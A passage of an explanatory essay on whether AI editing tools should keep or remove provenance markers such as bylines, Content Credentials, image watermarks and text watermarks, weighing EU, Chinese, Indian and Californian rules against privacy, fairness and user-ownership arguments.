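# Should Language Models Preserve or Strip Provenance Markers When Editing Existing Content?

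## Kinds of provenance marker and what editing does to them

A provenance marker is any sign, attached to a piece of content or embedded in it, that shows who made the content, who owns it or how it came about. Examples include a photographer's byline, a stock agency's logo across a picture, a copyright notice at the foot of an article, and a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise text from its own AI model. People now ask language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to translate, paraphrase or retouch marked content, or to convert it to another file type. This editing removes some of the markers, sometimes because the user wanted them gone and sometimes because nobody thought about them.

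AI companies now face the practical questions of whether a model should try to keep provenance markers when it edits content, and whether it should refuse when a user asks it to remove one. These questions have become more pressing since August 2026, when EU law began to require providers to mark what their systems generate.

The effect of editing depends heavily on the kind of marker. For photographs and video, *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) lists visible and invisible watermarks, embedded metadata and digital signatures. Signatures and metadata usually come together, and AI-written text now has its own watermarks, so this section groups markers into four kinds: visible marks and written notices, signed metadata, watermarks in images and sound, and statistical watermarks in text.

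One news item can carry all four kinds of marker. Suppose a press photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that signs its files. Her agency embeds an imperceptible watermark in the pixels. It has an AI model write the English caption, whose wording carries a statistical watermark, and prints her byline underneath. An editor at a foreign newspaper then gives the picture, caption and byline to an AI assistant and asks for a Spanish caption and a square crop.

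### Visible marks and written notices

A visible mark is one that people can see without a tool, such as an overlay, an "AI-generated" badge, a byline, or a copyright line. Many claim ownership. *Beyond Invisibility* (2025) notes that image owners have long used visible watermarks against piracy. Others disclose how the content was made. OpenAI, for instance, tells users who want a visible disclosure on a generated image to ask for one in the prompt. Anyone can type a name under a picture, so a visible mark is backed only by the word of whoever added it.

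Editing can remove visible marks. For example, cropping the left side of an image removes an overlay placed there. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives this example and treats visible marks as the less reliable kind for this reason.

Language models can usually perceive these marks. Current models accept images as well as text, and OpenAI lists reading visible text in images as one of its models' abilities. Models may miss small or faint print, such as a notice in a corner. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, software shrinks large images before Claude receives them, which can make text harder to read. A picture of 3840 by 2160 pixels, for example, reaches the company's recent models at 2576 by 1449.

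The photographer's byline is ordinary text under the caption, so the model can read it easily. It can copy the name into the Spanish version, or leave the line out because the editor asked only for a caption. Of the four markers on the flood picture, the byline most clearly depends on what the model writes to survive.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content. Signed metadata also carries a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body hosted by the Linux Foundation, and the record attached to a file is called a Content Credential. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares this record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. The record can include the file's history, such as whether someone cropped,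 resized or translated the content and whether AI was used to make or edit it.

So a Content Credential mostly records how content was made, on the authority of whoever signed it, which for the flood picture is the camera. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, does not judge whether a given record is "good" or "bad". Software that checks a credential establishes that the record belongs to the file, is correctly formed and has not been altered, but not that the street flooded on the day the newspaper thinks it did. OpenAI likewise cautions that its own signals do not guarantee that content is accurate, unedited, legally owned or shown in the right context.

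Anyone can read a Content Credential with suitable software, including free public checkers. OpenAI runs one that looks for the company's own marks in images, audio files and PDFs. Social media platforms label AI content inconsistently. IPTC, the body behind the metadata standards that news agencies use, reported on a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube had correctly labelled all the images and video from OpenAI's models, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta AI records the origin of its images in a different metadata field, so whether an image is labelled depends on which fields a platform's software checks.

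A language model given the picture receives the image but not the credential. Anthropic says Claude receives no metadata from the images users send, and OpenAI says its models process neither metadata nor original file names. The model therefore cannot tell a signed photograph from an unsigned copy. If the editor asked whether the picture had a Content Credential, the model could only guess unless another program had checked.

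### Watermarks in images and sound

An AI watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself, such as in the pixels of a photograph or the sound of a recording, that a detector can find. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known system. OpenAI added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and it also keeps C2PA metadata on the images (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). OpenAI uses both because metadata holds more detail but is lost more easily than the watermark.

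A watermark's meaning depends on who added it. OpenAI's shows that a file came from OpenAI's tools. The agency's watermark on the flood picture is of a kind described by C2PA, which links content to its Content Credential so that someone who finds the picture without its metadata can still trace the record. The watermark pattern can hold little more than that link.

Only a detector can read an invisible watermark, and each company's detector generally looks for that company's marks. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* points out that someone trying to remove an invisible watermark cannot be certain of having succeeded without access to the detector. The same is true of someone trying to keep one. The editor is happy to keep the agency's watermark, but she cannot check whether it survived her square crop unless the agency gives her a way to do so.

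The model can't read a watermark designed to be invisible to people either, and Anthropic tells developers not to rely on Claude to say whether an image is AI-generated. Watermarks of this type often survive screenshots that would destroy metadata, but OpenAI says that compression, cropping, added noise and format conversion can degrade them. The agency's mark might therefore survive the crop, but neither the user nor the model would know whether it had.

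### Statistical watermarks in text

A text watermark is a pattern hidden in the choice of words. When several next words would work equally well, a secret key determines which one the model uses, and a detector with the same key can later test whether the text fits the pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a cold day that the model might call "overcast" or "grey". Neither word would stand out to a reader, but a few hundred words contain enough of these choices to provide evidence of the watermark.

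Anthropic says that a detected watermark shows that Claude was likely involved at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The watermark is not evidence of ownership or authorship.

Few people can read these marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview, open to regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and some others. OpenAI began watermarking text in October 2026, for users in the EU and for developers anywhere who switch it on. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls the technology early and significantly limited, and the company restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Each company also has its own key, so if the agency's caption came from ChatGPT and the editor works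 with Claude, Anthropic's detector would find nothing in the caption.

There is no reason to expect the model to detect the pattern, because it receives the words of the caption without a key. The model also does not control whether its own output is watermarked. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark operates only at the sampling layer, where software picks the next word from the candidates the model has ranked, so asking the model to leave the watermark out would presumably change nothing.

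Translation weakens this kind of marker because it replaces the words that held the pattern. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, which accompanied the open release of Google's method, says the mark survives cutting out a passage, changing a few words or mild paraphrasing, but that a thorough rewrite or a translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The editor's Spanish caption has therefore probably lost the agency's watermark, though it may well have gained Claude's. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, since Claude generated every word.

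That would hold even if a person had written the English. When Anthropic announced the scheme, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could end up marking them with an AI signature. The warning is right for translation but looks overstated for light proofreading, because only the corrections can carry the pattern and there may be too few of them to detect.

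### The model and the software around it

When a file loses its provenance marker during AI editing, the software around the model has often removed it, not the model itself. A model takes in text, and sometimes an image cut into small patches, and produces words or pixels. Ordinary software accepts the upload, shrinks the picture, passes it to the model, runs any tools the model calls, and writes the finished file, which it may or may not sign.

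Even for a simple crop, the language model and the software that writes the image file can be separate. OpenAI's main language models use a tool to send image work to a separate image model. According to Anthropic, Claude can interpret images but cannot edit or create them. Anthropic's products still return image files with Content Credentials attached, so other software writes those files on Claude's instructions.

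Many markers disappear in this outer layer. C2PA warns that taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file through the wrong program can strip its credential, and OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or changing the format can too. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* acknowledges that social media platforms still commonly remove metadata, although some of them have adopted the standard.

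A user on OpenAI's community forum asked, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?* The user had an image from OpenAI's own tools that passed the company's public checker, with both the Content Credential and the SynthID watermark intact. After the user uploaded it to ChatGPT, the copy available inside the chat seemed to contain only the bare image data. One unanswered post is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles files in general, but if the user read the file correctly, the credential was gone before the model could do anything about it.

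Other software keeps the credential. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* says that Adobe applications that support the feature keep existing C2PA data through editing, and that when a user combines several pictures, the new file gets its own record with the details of each source. The flood picture could therefore keep its credential after a square crop in one program and lose it after the same crop in another.

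The software can also pass provenance information to the model. OpenAI offers developers a service that examines an image and reports whether it found a Content Credential, whether the credential is trusted, who issued it, and which model made the picture and when. A company could run a check like this on every upload and give the model the result as a line of text. The whole system can therefore read markers that the model can't see, and more engineering could partly close that gap. The gap also limits what instructions to the model can achieve on their own. An instruction to keep bylines would mostly work, but an instruction to keep Content Credentials would do nothing unless somebody also changed the program that writes the file.

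### Three kinds of request

The newspaper editor made an ordinary request for a Spanish caption and a square picture. Any provenance markers removed in the process are an incidental loss, a side effect of an edit she wanted for another reason.

Suppose a different user pastes in the English caption and writes "make this sound human". This user might find the prose stiff, or might equally be a freelancer who promised a client there would be no AI text and now wants to hide that there is some. Even a user with detection in mind may not be thinking of watermarks, since commercial AI detectors such as Pangram, as Anthropic explains, lack the key and look for habits of phrasing instead. The rewriting itself also reveals little about the user's purpose. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes users who paraphrase watermarked text before publishing because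 they do not want to disclose that they used a model, but any copy-editor might make the same changes. The rewriting weakens the watermark whatever the user's purpose.

In an open removal request, the user says or makes evident that the aim is to get rid of the marker. For example, a user might ask the assistant to remove the photographer's name and anything that shows an AI wrote the caption. This does not make the request dishonest. An agency may want its own logo off a picture it owns, and a photographer working somewhere dangerous may have good reason not to publish a full record of how she took it. C2PA itself strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain provenance data goes into a file.

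There are broadly four views of what a model should do when asked to edit content that carries provenance markers. The first is that the model and its software should keep every marker they can read. The second is that the user should decide, since they may own the content and usually know more about why a marker should stay or go. The third is that the model should generally help with edits, even those that incidentally remove markers, and refuse only when the user's aim is to hide where the content came from. The fourth is that preserving old markers matters less, and the system should add a new one to whatever it produces, whether or not the old ones survived.

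## The case for preserving every marker the system can read

People who want AI systems to keep every readable marker argue on behalf of those who receive content after others have edited it, such as readers, fact-checkers and picture buyers. They had no say in the edits and usually have no copy of the original. If an assistant drops the camera's Content Credential when cropping the flood picture, someone who later sees the picture online can't restore the credential and will probably never learn that it existed.

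The EU has turned part of this view into rules. In June 2026 it published a Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, written by independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the Code is voluntary and sets out practical steps for meeting the AI Act's transparency rules. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the Commission counted 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the picture agency Getty Images.

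### The downstream reader's argument

The argument depends first on the loss being hard to undo. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, judged forensic detectors, which look for traces of AI generation without relying on any marker, too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements. Readers can also try the AI companies' own watermark detectors, but fact-checkers must currently upload an image to each company's checker in turn, according to an IPTC analysis that the picture agencies' association CEPIC republished as *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Even then they learn only whether one of those companies' tools was involved. These detectors would not reveal that a camera had signed the original photograph, so a genuine picture may lose more than a synthetic one when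 its metadata disappears.

The loss is not always permanent, however, since the reader could recover the record through the agency's watermark if that survived the crop.

Supporters also argue that keeping a marker places little burden on the editor. This is true of metadata, which software can copy to the new file automatically, and of the byline, which takes up one line. But the model could keep the caption's text watermark only by leaving the caption in English.

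Third, a provenance record survives only if every program that handles the file keeps it. Suppose five programs handle the flood picture between the camera and the reader, and each keeps the credential nine times in ten, independently of the others. The credential then reaches the reader about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If one of the five always strips metadata, the credential never reaches the reader. This is a good reason for every program to preserve markers, but it also limits what an AI company can achieve alone. If a social network strips metadata on upload, people who see the picture there won't get the credential even if the assistant preserved it, though preserving it still helps the newspaper's picture desk.

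The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) made perhaps the most careful version of this case during the drafting of the Code. It wanted the Code to require companies to keep system provenance, its term for the record of which tools and models handled the content, what they did and in what order. Each company would then add its own entry. Companies would by default leave out information that leads back to individuals or sensitive original files, and could delete it from an existing record if the person concerned asked or if the record did not need it. So even a strong supporter of preservation does not want to keep every field in every file, and the privacy objection applies partly to a cruder version of the view.

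Picture agencies have an extra interest in preserving markers, because the same metadata can carry credit and licensing information. CEPIC says it supports standards that strengthen "transparency, trust and rights management". IPTC suggests that another part of the Code, on how companies present detection results, might oblige them to show readers the metadata that publishers have added. If that reading is right, a credit line that the assistant preserves could appear whenever somebody checks the picture.

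### Measure 1.2 of the Code

Measure 1.2 of the Code, "Non-removal of markings", commits signatories to "best efforts" to preserve metadata markings, both on content that users put into their systems and on content that the systems produce. The Code uses "will", as in this measure, for steps that signatories must take to comply, and "may" or "encouraged" for voluntary steps.

When a user supplies content with metadata markings and the AI system transforms it, the signatory must retain those markings and must not intentionally alter or remove them. This duty applies as far as retention is technically feasible and the markings are recognisable under open standards. It applies to the AI system, which includes the software around the model. The model does not normally receive the metadata, so the signatory could comply fully without training the model to preserve markings.

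The word "intentionally" applies to altering and removing but apparently not to retaining. A company whose software drops credentials because nobody wrote the code to copy them has still failed to retain them, even though it didn't remove them on purpose. On the plain wording, its only defence would be that retention was not technically feasible. That defence would be hard to argue for a simple image crop, since some editing programs already keep C2PA data through edits.

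It is less clear whether the duty covers a camera's credential, which records that a picture did *not* come from an AI system. Most of the Code concerns marks of AI origin, but the retention clause is not limited to them. By contrast, the passage encouraging online platforms to preserve metadata refers to markings "for AI-generated or manipulated content". Reading the duty to include camera credentials therefore fits the wording better, and it is the only reading that helps the press photographer.

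The exception for good-faith processing lets signatories modify, transform or replace existing metadata when necessary to keep it accurate and functional after an edit, or for other specific legitimate purposes, such as security audits and research. Without this exception, the duty to retain metadata could make it misleading, for example by leaving a description of the uncropped photograph attached to the cropped version. WITNESS had also asked for an explicit exception for personal information. The final text doesn't include one, although "such as" leaves room for purposes it doesn't list.

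**The ban in signatories' terms.** Signatories must prohibit customers and other third parties from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata markings. They can put this ban in their acceptable use policy, terms and conditions or product documentation. Those who release open-source systems need only alert users to it as a best practice. The clause states that nobody can guarantee compliance or enforcement downstream.

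**Third-party marks.** A signatory has a duty to retain metadata marks that somebody else added, but does not take on responsibility for them. These two rules are compatible if the newspaper's assistant has to pass on the camera's credential but does not have to vouch for it or make sure that it works. The earlier *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is clearer, because it left the provider that created a mark responsible for making it detectable.

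**Circumvention tools.** Signatories may not market or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" on AI content. This clause is broader than the others because machine-readable markings include watermarks. It would bar a signatory from selling an app for stripping watermarks or advertising someone else's. It probably does not cover a general-purpose assistant that helps one user remove one mark, since that is not the assistant's purpose. Measure 1.2 therefore gives almost no guidance on how a model should handle an individual removal request.

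The first draft of the Code, in the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), was much closer to preserving everything, but the measure changed considerably between then and June.

| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What systems must keep | All existing detectable marks | Existing metadata, where feasible | Existing metadata markings, where feasible and recognisable under open standards |
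| Required effort | "Appropriate measures" that ensure retention | "Best efforts" | "Best efforts" |
| What the terms must forbid | Removing or tampering with marks | Intentionally removing or tampering with marks | Intentionally removing or tampering with metadata markings |
| History of the content | Check the provenance of inputs and record every step | Optional | Optional |
| Tools for removing marks | Not in the measure | Not in the measure | Signatories may not market or promote them |

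The chairs of the drafting groups explained changes of this kind in general terms, saying that the second draft made voluntary whatever they thought went beyond the AI Act. The Act's marking rule, Article 50(2), requires providers to mark what their systems produce but does not mention markers already on the input. WITNESS objected to making the whole history optional. It thought the drafters were giving up information about tools and edits, partly to protect information about people, when they could have separated the two.

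### Why the retention duty covers metadata and not watermarks

Measure 1.2 gives no reason for leaving watermarks out of the retention duty, so any explanation is an inference from the rest of the Code.

The most likely reason is that one company's software usually cannot read another's watermark. The drafters noted that when they published the Code, interoperability standards existed only for signed metadata, and the words "recognisable as per open standards" reflect this. A company could not deliberately follow a duty to keep marks it can't detect, and a regulator would find it hard to check whether the company had complied.

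Watermarks are also part of the content, so any change to pixels or words may damage them. Metadata is separate, and software can crop a picture and carry its metadata over. The Code treats free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, as unable to carry metadata, so a user who pastes a caption into a chat window gives the assistant nothing that the retention duty could apply to.

The Code instead places the burden on whoever adds the watermark. As far as is technically feasible, signatories must ensure that their combined marking and detection withstand ordinary processing, including cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and "translation cycles". If the agency's caption came from ChatGPT and the watermark does not survive Claude's translation, that is a problem for OpenAI's marking system, not a breach by Anthropic.

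This division of labour makes sense for now, but one reason for it may soon weaken. By 2 February 2027 signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, through a common way of sending queries to the right detector, a publicly readable signpost in the content, or a shared detection service. An image editor could then check an upload for another company's watermark and check again after the edit. If the mark had gone, the editor might use gentler compression or at least warn the user. Supporters of preservation could then reasonably argue for extending the duty to watermarks in images and sound. The case for text would hardly change, partly because the Code lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, and partly because a translation would still replace the original words.

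### How companies have written the ban

A ban on tampering is hard to find in the main policies of the largest AI companies, even though signatories had to write one into their terms or documentation.

The rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that apply to every user do not mention watermarks, metadata or Content Credentials. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the document, dates it 12 November 2026, so the text's age does not explain the omission. Several of the rules would cover dishonest removal. They forbid impersonating people or creating fake personas to mislead audiences about where content came from, submitting AI-assisted work without proper attribution, and bypassing restrictions or guardrails in Anthropic's products. A freelancer who strips a credential to pass off an AI picture as a photograph would probably break the attribution rule. Someone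 who strips it without meaning to deceive anyone would break none of them, unless a credential counts as a guardrail. Anthropic's help article on how it carries out its commitments under the Code does not prohibit removing marks either.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) explicitly ban removing provenance markers for only one product, Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Its customers must not intentionally remove or alter OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must hold their own users to the same rule. "Indicators" is broader than the Code's "metadata markings" and would include an audio watermark. The section on images and video has no such ban.

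The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbade users from deceptively claiming that a human alone had created generated content. That wording is older than the Code and covers false claims about origin, but not the removal of marks.

The Code allows companies to put the ban in their documentation, so its absence from these texts does not prove a breach. The rules are also very new, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expected providers of systems already on the market in August to get four more months, until the beginning of December, to meet their marking obligations. Still, a ban that users are unlikely to see will not change what many of them do. Even a prominent ban binds only the user, so the company has to decide separately whether its model should refuse such requests, comply, or comply with a warning.

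### Rules in China, India and California

Other governments have also legislated against removal, and they differ in whom they bind and in whether the motive matters.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's marking rule. They forbid any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing the required labels, and from providing others with tools or services for doing so. The ban covers both visible and metadata labels. It applies directly to users, whereas the Code applies to them only through a company's terms. However, the ban covers only malicious acts. The Measures also allow a provider to supply content without a visible label at a user's request, if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

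India's amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that let people create or modify synthetic content to label it and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. The services must not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove the label or the metadata, whatever the user's motive. Of the rules compared here, this comes closest to an instruction for an AI assistant, because a service that strips its own label at a user's request would seem to be enabling the removal. It protects only marks on synthetic content, though, so it would not protect the photographer's byline.

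California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in 2025, moving its start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking rule began to apply. The act requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. As far as technically feasible, the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. From January 2027, the amendment also bars large online platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data or digital signatures that follow an established standard, whereas the EU Code only encourages platforms to preserve such metadata. If credentials have most often been lost on platforms, California's rule may help downstream readers more than another promise from AI companies. Measure 1.2 covers editing, which the platform rule does not.

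None of these rules requires an AI system to preserve every marker it can read. Copyright notices, for example, fall under separate law in the United States.

### What the rules leave unprotected

The flood picture shows how little the phrases "best efforts" and "technically feasible" guarantee. Measure 1.2 protects only one of the picture's four markers, the credential, and only if the company's software can carry it over. The assistant may lose the agency's watermark when cropping the picture, lose the caption's watermark when translating it, and leave out the byline without breaching the measure. A company that wanted to follow the preservation view, and not just the Code, would have to add at least an instruction to keep bylines and notices.

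The more serious difficulty is that anyone who wants to remove a marker can use a tool that the Code does not cover. The November list of provider signatories did not include Adobe, Amazon, Midjourney or xAI. Companies outside the Code must still mark their own output if they offer it in the EU, but Article 50(2) on its own does not oblige them to keep existing markers. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are even harder to regulate. The first draft of the Code required their developers to build marking into the model's weights, but the drafters later dropped this requirement. WITNESS warned that individual and informal users of such models, including people who deliberately spread disinformation, would then have no obligation at any point.

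Lawyers noticed the same gap. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) observed that the second draft aimed to keep disclosures attached to the content, but did not suggest how businesses using AI could stop people from removing marks before passing the content on. Slaughter and May asked who would be liable if somebody stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it widely. If the provider's marking was robust and the platform had followed the Code's recommendations, that person would be the most at fault and the hardest to find.

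WITNESS replied to doubts about imperfect marking that "Imperfect friction is still friction", which is convincing for ordinary edits. The newspaper editor isn't trying to hide anything and may not know the credential exists, so she won't look for another tool to remove it. If her assistant keeps the credential by default, it survives. Her assistant shouldn't lose markers by accident just because other tools can remove them.

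The reply is weaker when a user openly asks to remove a marker. A determined deceiver who is refused can switch tools, though how easily depends on the skill and effort the alternatives require. A rule that protected every marker would also refuse people with no particular wish to deceive, such as an agency employee who wants to remove the agency's own logo from its own picture, and they are the most likely to give up.

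## The case for letting the user decide

Supporters of the second view say people may remove a name, a badge or a file's history from content that belongs to them, much as they may delete a paragraph they wrote. A word processor lets users clear the author's name from a document without giving a reason. They argue that an assistant that refuses to do the same is working against the person it is supposed to help.

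People defend letting the user decide on grounds of privacy, fairness and authority over one's own work. These arguments are separate and concern partly different markers, so a reader could accept one and reject the others. The people and companies who make the best versions of them argue for much less than letting users strip everything.

### Privacy

WITNESS wanted the EU Code to protect the record of tools and edits, but it has also warned in detail about what such records can expose. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which it launched in Geneva in July 2026, describes seven scenarios in which provenance records help somebody identify, profile or watch people. The scenarios are fictional, so they show how exposure could happen but not how often it does.

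Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, quotes one such example at length in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled production software because her distributors abroad require it. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to the Content Credential of every file she exports. She has never opened the advanced settings panel where she could turn this off. Late in production, she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She sends the clip to a press freedom group overseas, meaning to stay anonymous, but its Content Credential includes her name.

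The filmmaker's name is stored in an identity extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate body from C2PA. LF Decentralized Trust's *C2PA & CAWG* (2025) describes C2PA as covering "what and how" and CAWG as covering "who". C2PA can therefore fairly say in its *Due Diligence Actions* that its standard is opt-in, requires no sensitive information, and since version 2.0 has barred explicit personal information from its controlled assertions (a class of entries in the record). This doesn't help the filmmaker much, because her software opted in for her.

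Letting the user decide wouldn't have helped her either. She doesn't know that the file contains her name, so she wouldn't have asked an assistant trimming the clip to remove the credential too. An assistant that obeys every removal request would have exposed her, and so would one that refuses them all. She needed software that left her identity out by default or warned her before export. The scenario is therefore better evidence against careless defaults and silently preserving metadata than for obeying every request. But once somebody has warned her, she has to be able to remove her name from the file, and the assistant shouldn't overrule her.

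WITNESS still supports provenance. Its AI infrastructure manager, Jacobo Castellanos, called it "a key tool for reclaiming trust" at the launch, according to WITNESS, and asked for infrastructure that authenticates content while protecting the people who make it.

A second scenario is harder to deal with because the people in it are careful. A human rights organisation documents war crimes and keeps its staff's names out of the records. In safer regions, it uses the same tool to publish work under its own name. Anyone can search that published work, and services that index C2PA records make the tool's signature searchable too. A government finds the same signature on the anonymous footage from the conflict zone. So few people there use the tool that the match, together with the organisation's known presence in the area, identifies it as the source.

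Cameras raise a similar problem. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) describes how someone could collect every picture on the web signed with one cryptographic key and search them for clues to the photographer's identity. If many devices share a key, it no longer identifies one person, but anyone who extracts it from a single device can sign fakes with it, which casts doubt on pictures from all the others.

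Better signing methods may eventually ease this trade-off. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explores options from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One of its examples is a photographer of human rights abuses who wants to show that she works for a particular news agency without revealing which of its photographers she is. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify her either, since a government might force it to name her. Someone whose camera or software has no such option may have to remove the whole credential to be safe.

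Privacy is a weaker reason to remove the marks that AI companies add themselves. Anthropic says that neither its text watermark nor the credential it attaches to files contains identifying information, and that nobody can trace the watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat. If so, a user gains no anonymity by removing them. Anthropic's assurance doesn't cover whatever a camera or editing program wrote into a file before the user uploaded it.

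The case for letting the user decide doesn't cover records that companies keep on their own servers, because removing markers from a file doesn't change those records. The Code lists logging, in which a provider records each piece of content it generates, as an optional extra. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that logging must preserve privacy but that the Code doesn't explain in detail how.

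### Fairness to people who rely on AI help

Masnick objected on Techdirt on 20 August 2026 to AI-origin marks that don't name anyone. He argues that a text watermark reduces every use of AI to a yes or no, so someone who had a model write a whole essay can end up with the same mark as someone who had it fix their English. He contrasts this with the REAL Rating, a one-to-five scale of how much AI contributed to a piece of work.

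He thinks the people harmed most will be those with good reasons to use these tools, particularly non-native English speakers and some disabled people. He has no sympathy for users who are upset because they can no longer cheat. He worries that people hostile to any use of AI now have a detector they can use to accuse everyone else. He criticizes the EU's rule more than the companies that follow it.

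Masnick largely accepts that light grammar corrections leave too little of the watermark to detect. Translation is a harder case, because a writer who drafts a letter in Portuguese and has Claude translate it gets a fully watermarked text, even though the argument, facts and order are the writer's own. The same is largely true for a disabled writer who dictates rough notes and asks for clean prose.

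Masnick reads the Code as not requiring marks on text that a model has only cleaned up, spellchecked or translated. His complaint is therefore strongest for translation, where Anthropic's system leaves a detectable mark even though the law may not require one.

The detector is restricted, so an angry commenter can't use it yet, though Anthropic plans to widen access. But educational organisations are already eligible for access, and a university's suspicion can do a foreign student more harm than a stranger's.

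A compliant model wouldn't solve the problem. If the Portuguese writer asks Claude to reword the translation, Claude chooses the new words too, so they also carry the watermark. Only the company can give this user a choice, by offering a setting or an exemption. Anthropic says it watermarks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Masnick finds this hard to believe, since websites routinely restrict features by country. OpenAI's later decision to start with users in the EU gives his doubt some support. But a regional limit wouldn't help a writer in Lisbon. Exempting translation would, but Masnick concedes that the company would then have to distinguish between kinds of text generation. It would also have to stop people from asking for a "translation" of something a model wrote.

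A more informative label might be fairer than either a bare mark or no mark. A label such as "Translated by AI from the author's Portuguese" would probably do the writer little harm. But somebody would have to record what the writer did with the tool, so a fairer label would mean less privacy. This trade-off hardly arises for plain text at present, because no machine-readable mark on it can hold that much detail.

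### Authority over one's own work

Some people object to a mark simply because a tool put it on their work without asking. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's image models complained about the visible sparkle that had begun to appear on generated pictures. When the user fed these pictures into Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, Flow treated the sparkle as an object in the scene, and the sparkle persisted, moved or became distorted from frame to frame. The user did not object to the invisible SynthID watermark, which had not interfered with the work.

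In November 2025, TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made by AI* reported that Google would keep its sparkle watermark on images from free and Pro users but remove it for subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan, who might need a clean picture for professional work. On 14 August 2026, Google made removal available to users generally. According to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026), this had been one of the ten most popular requests when Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of Gemini, asked users for their biggest complaints.

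The new setting, Media Watermark, covers images, video and music made in Gemini and Flow, and Google plans to add Search later. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* reports that SynthID and C2PA metadata stay on every file whichever option the user picks. The setting affects only what the user makes after changing it. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* notes that it doesn't remove the mark from files people have already downloaded.

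Google doesn't offer the choice where the law requires visible marks. It did not list those countries for Gemini at launch, but according to its help page for Flow, it applies the visible mark automatically for residents of India, South Korea and Vietnam. Thairath Online's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026) reported that Ultra subscribers in those three countries get the setting, and that organisational and educational accounts don't. Google's page, which is the better authority on its own product, lists no exception for Ultra.

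Woodward described the change as "a balance here between creative control and safety". Users now control how the picture looks, but still not whether a detector will recognise it. Search Engine Journal calls this "just a visual change", which understates what readers lose. Someone scrolling past a realistic picture of a flood would have noticed the sparkle. SynthID helps only if that person already has doubts and checks.

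Still, the loss is probably modest. Tom's Guide notes that many users were already cropping the sparkle out or removing it with editing software, so it mostly stayed on pictures whose makers didn't mind it. It was also of little use on a mock-up or an obvious illustration. And hiding the sparkle doesn't exempt anyone from other disclosure rules, such as YouTube's requirement that creators label realistic content showing events that never happened.

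Ownership supports users' authority over the invisible marks less clearly than over the visible ones. Google doesn't claim ownership of what people generate with Flow, and Anthropic says its watermark has no bearing on who owns a text. But even if users own their files, ownership usually includes the right to change how something looks, and much less clearly the right to stop others from finding out its history. For example, a car's owner may repaint it but may not wind back the odometer before selling it. Google's compromise roughly follows this distinction.

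The setting also means the model doesn't have to decide whether to remove the mark, because the user chooses before the picture is made. The decision is harder when a user returns with a picture from last spring and asks Gemini to remove the visible sparkle. Google would now give the user a new picture without the sparkle, so refusing does very little good as long as the user made the picture, the invisible marks survive the edit, and no local law requires a visible mark.

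### After separating identity from AI origin

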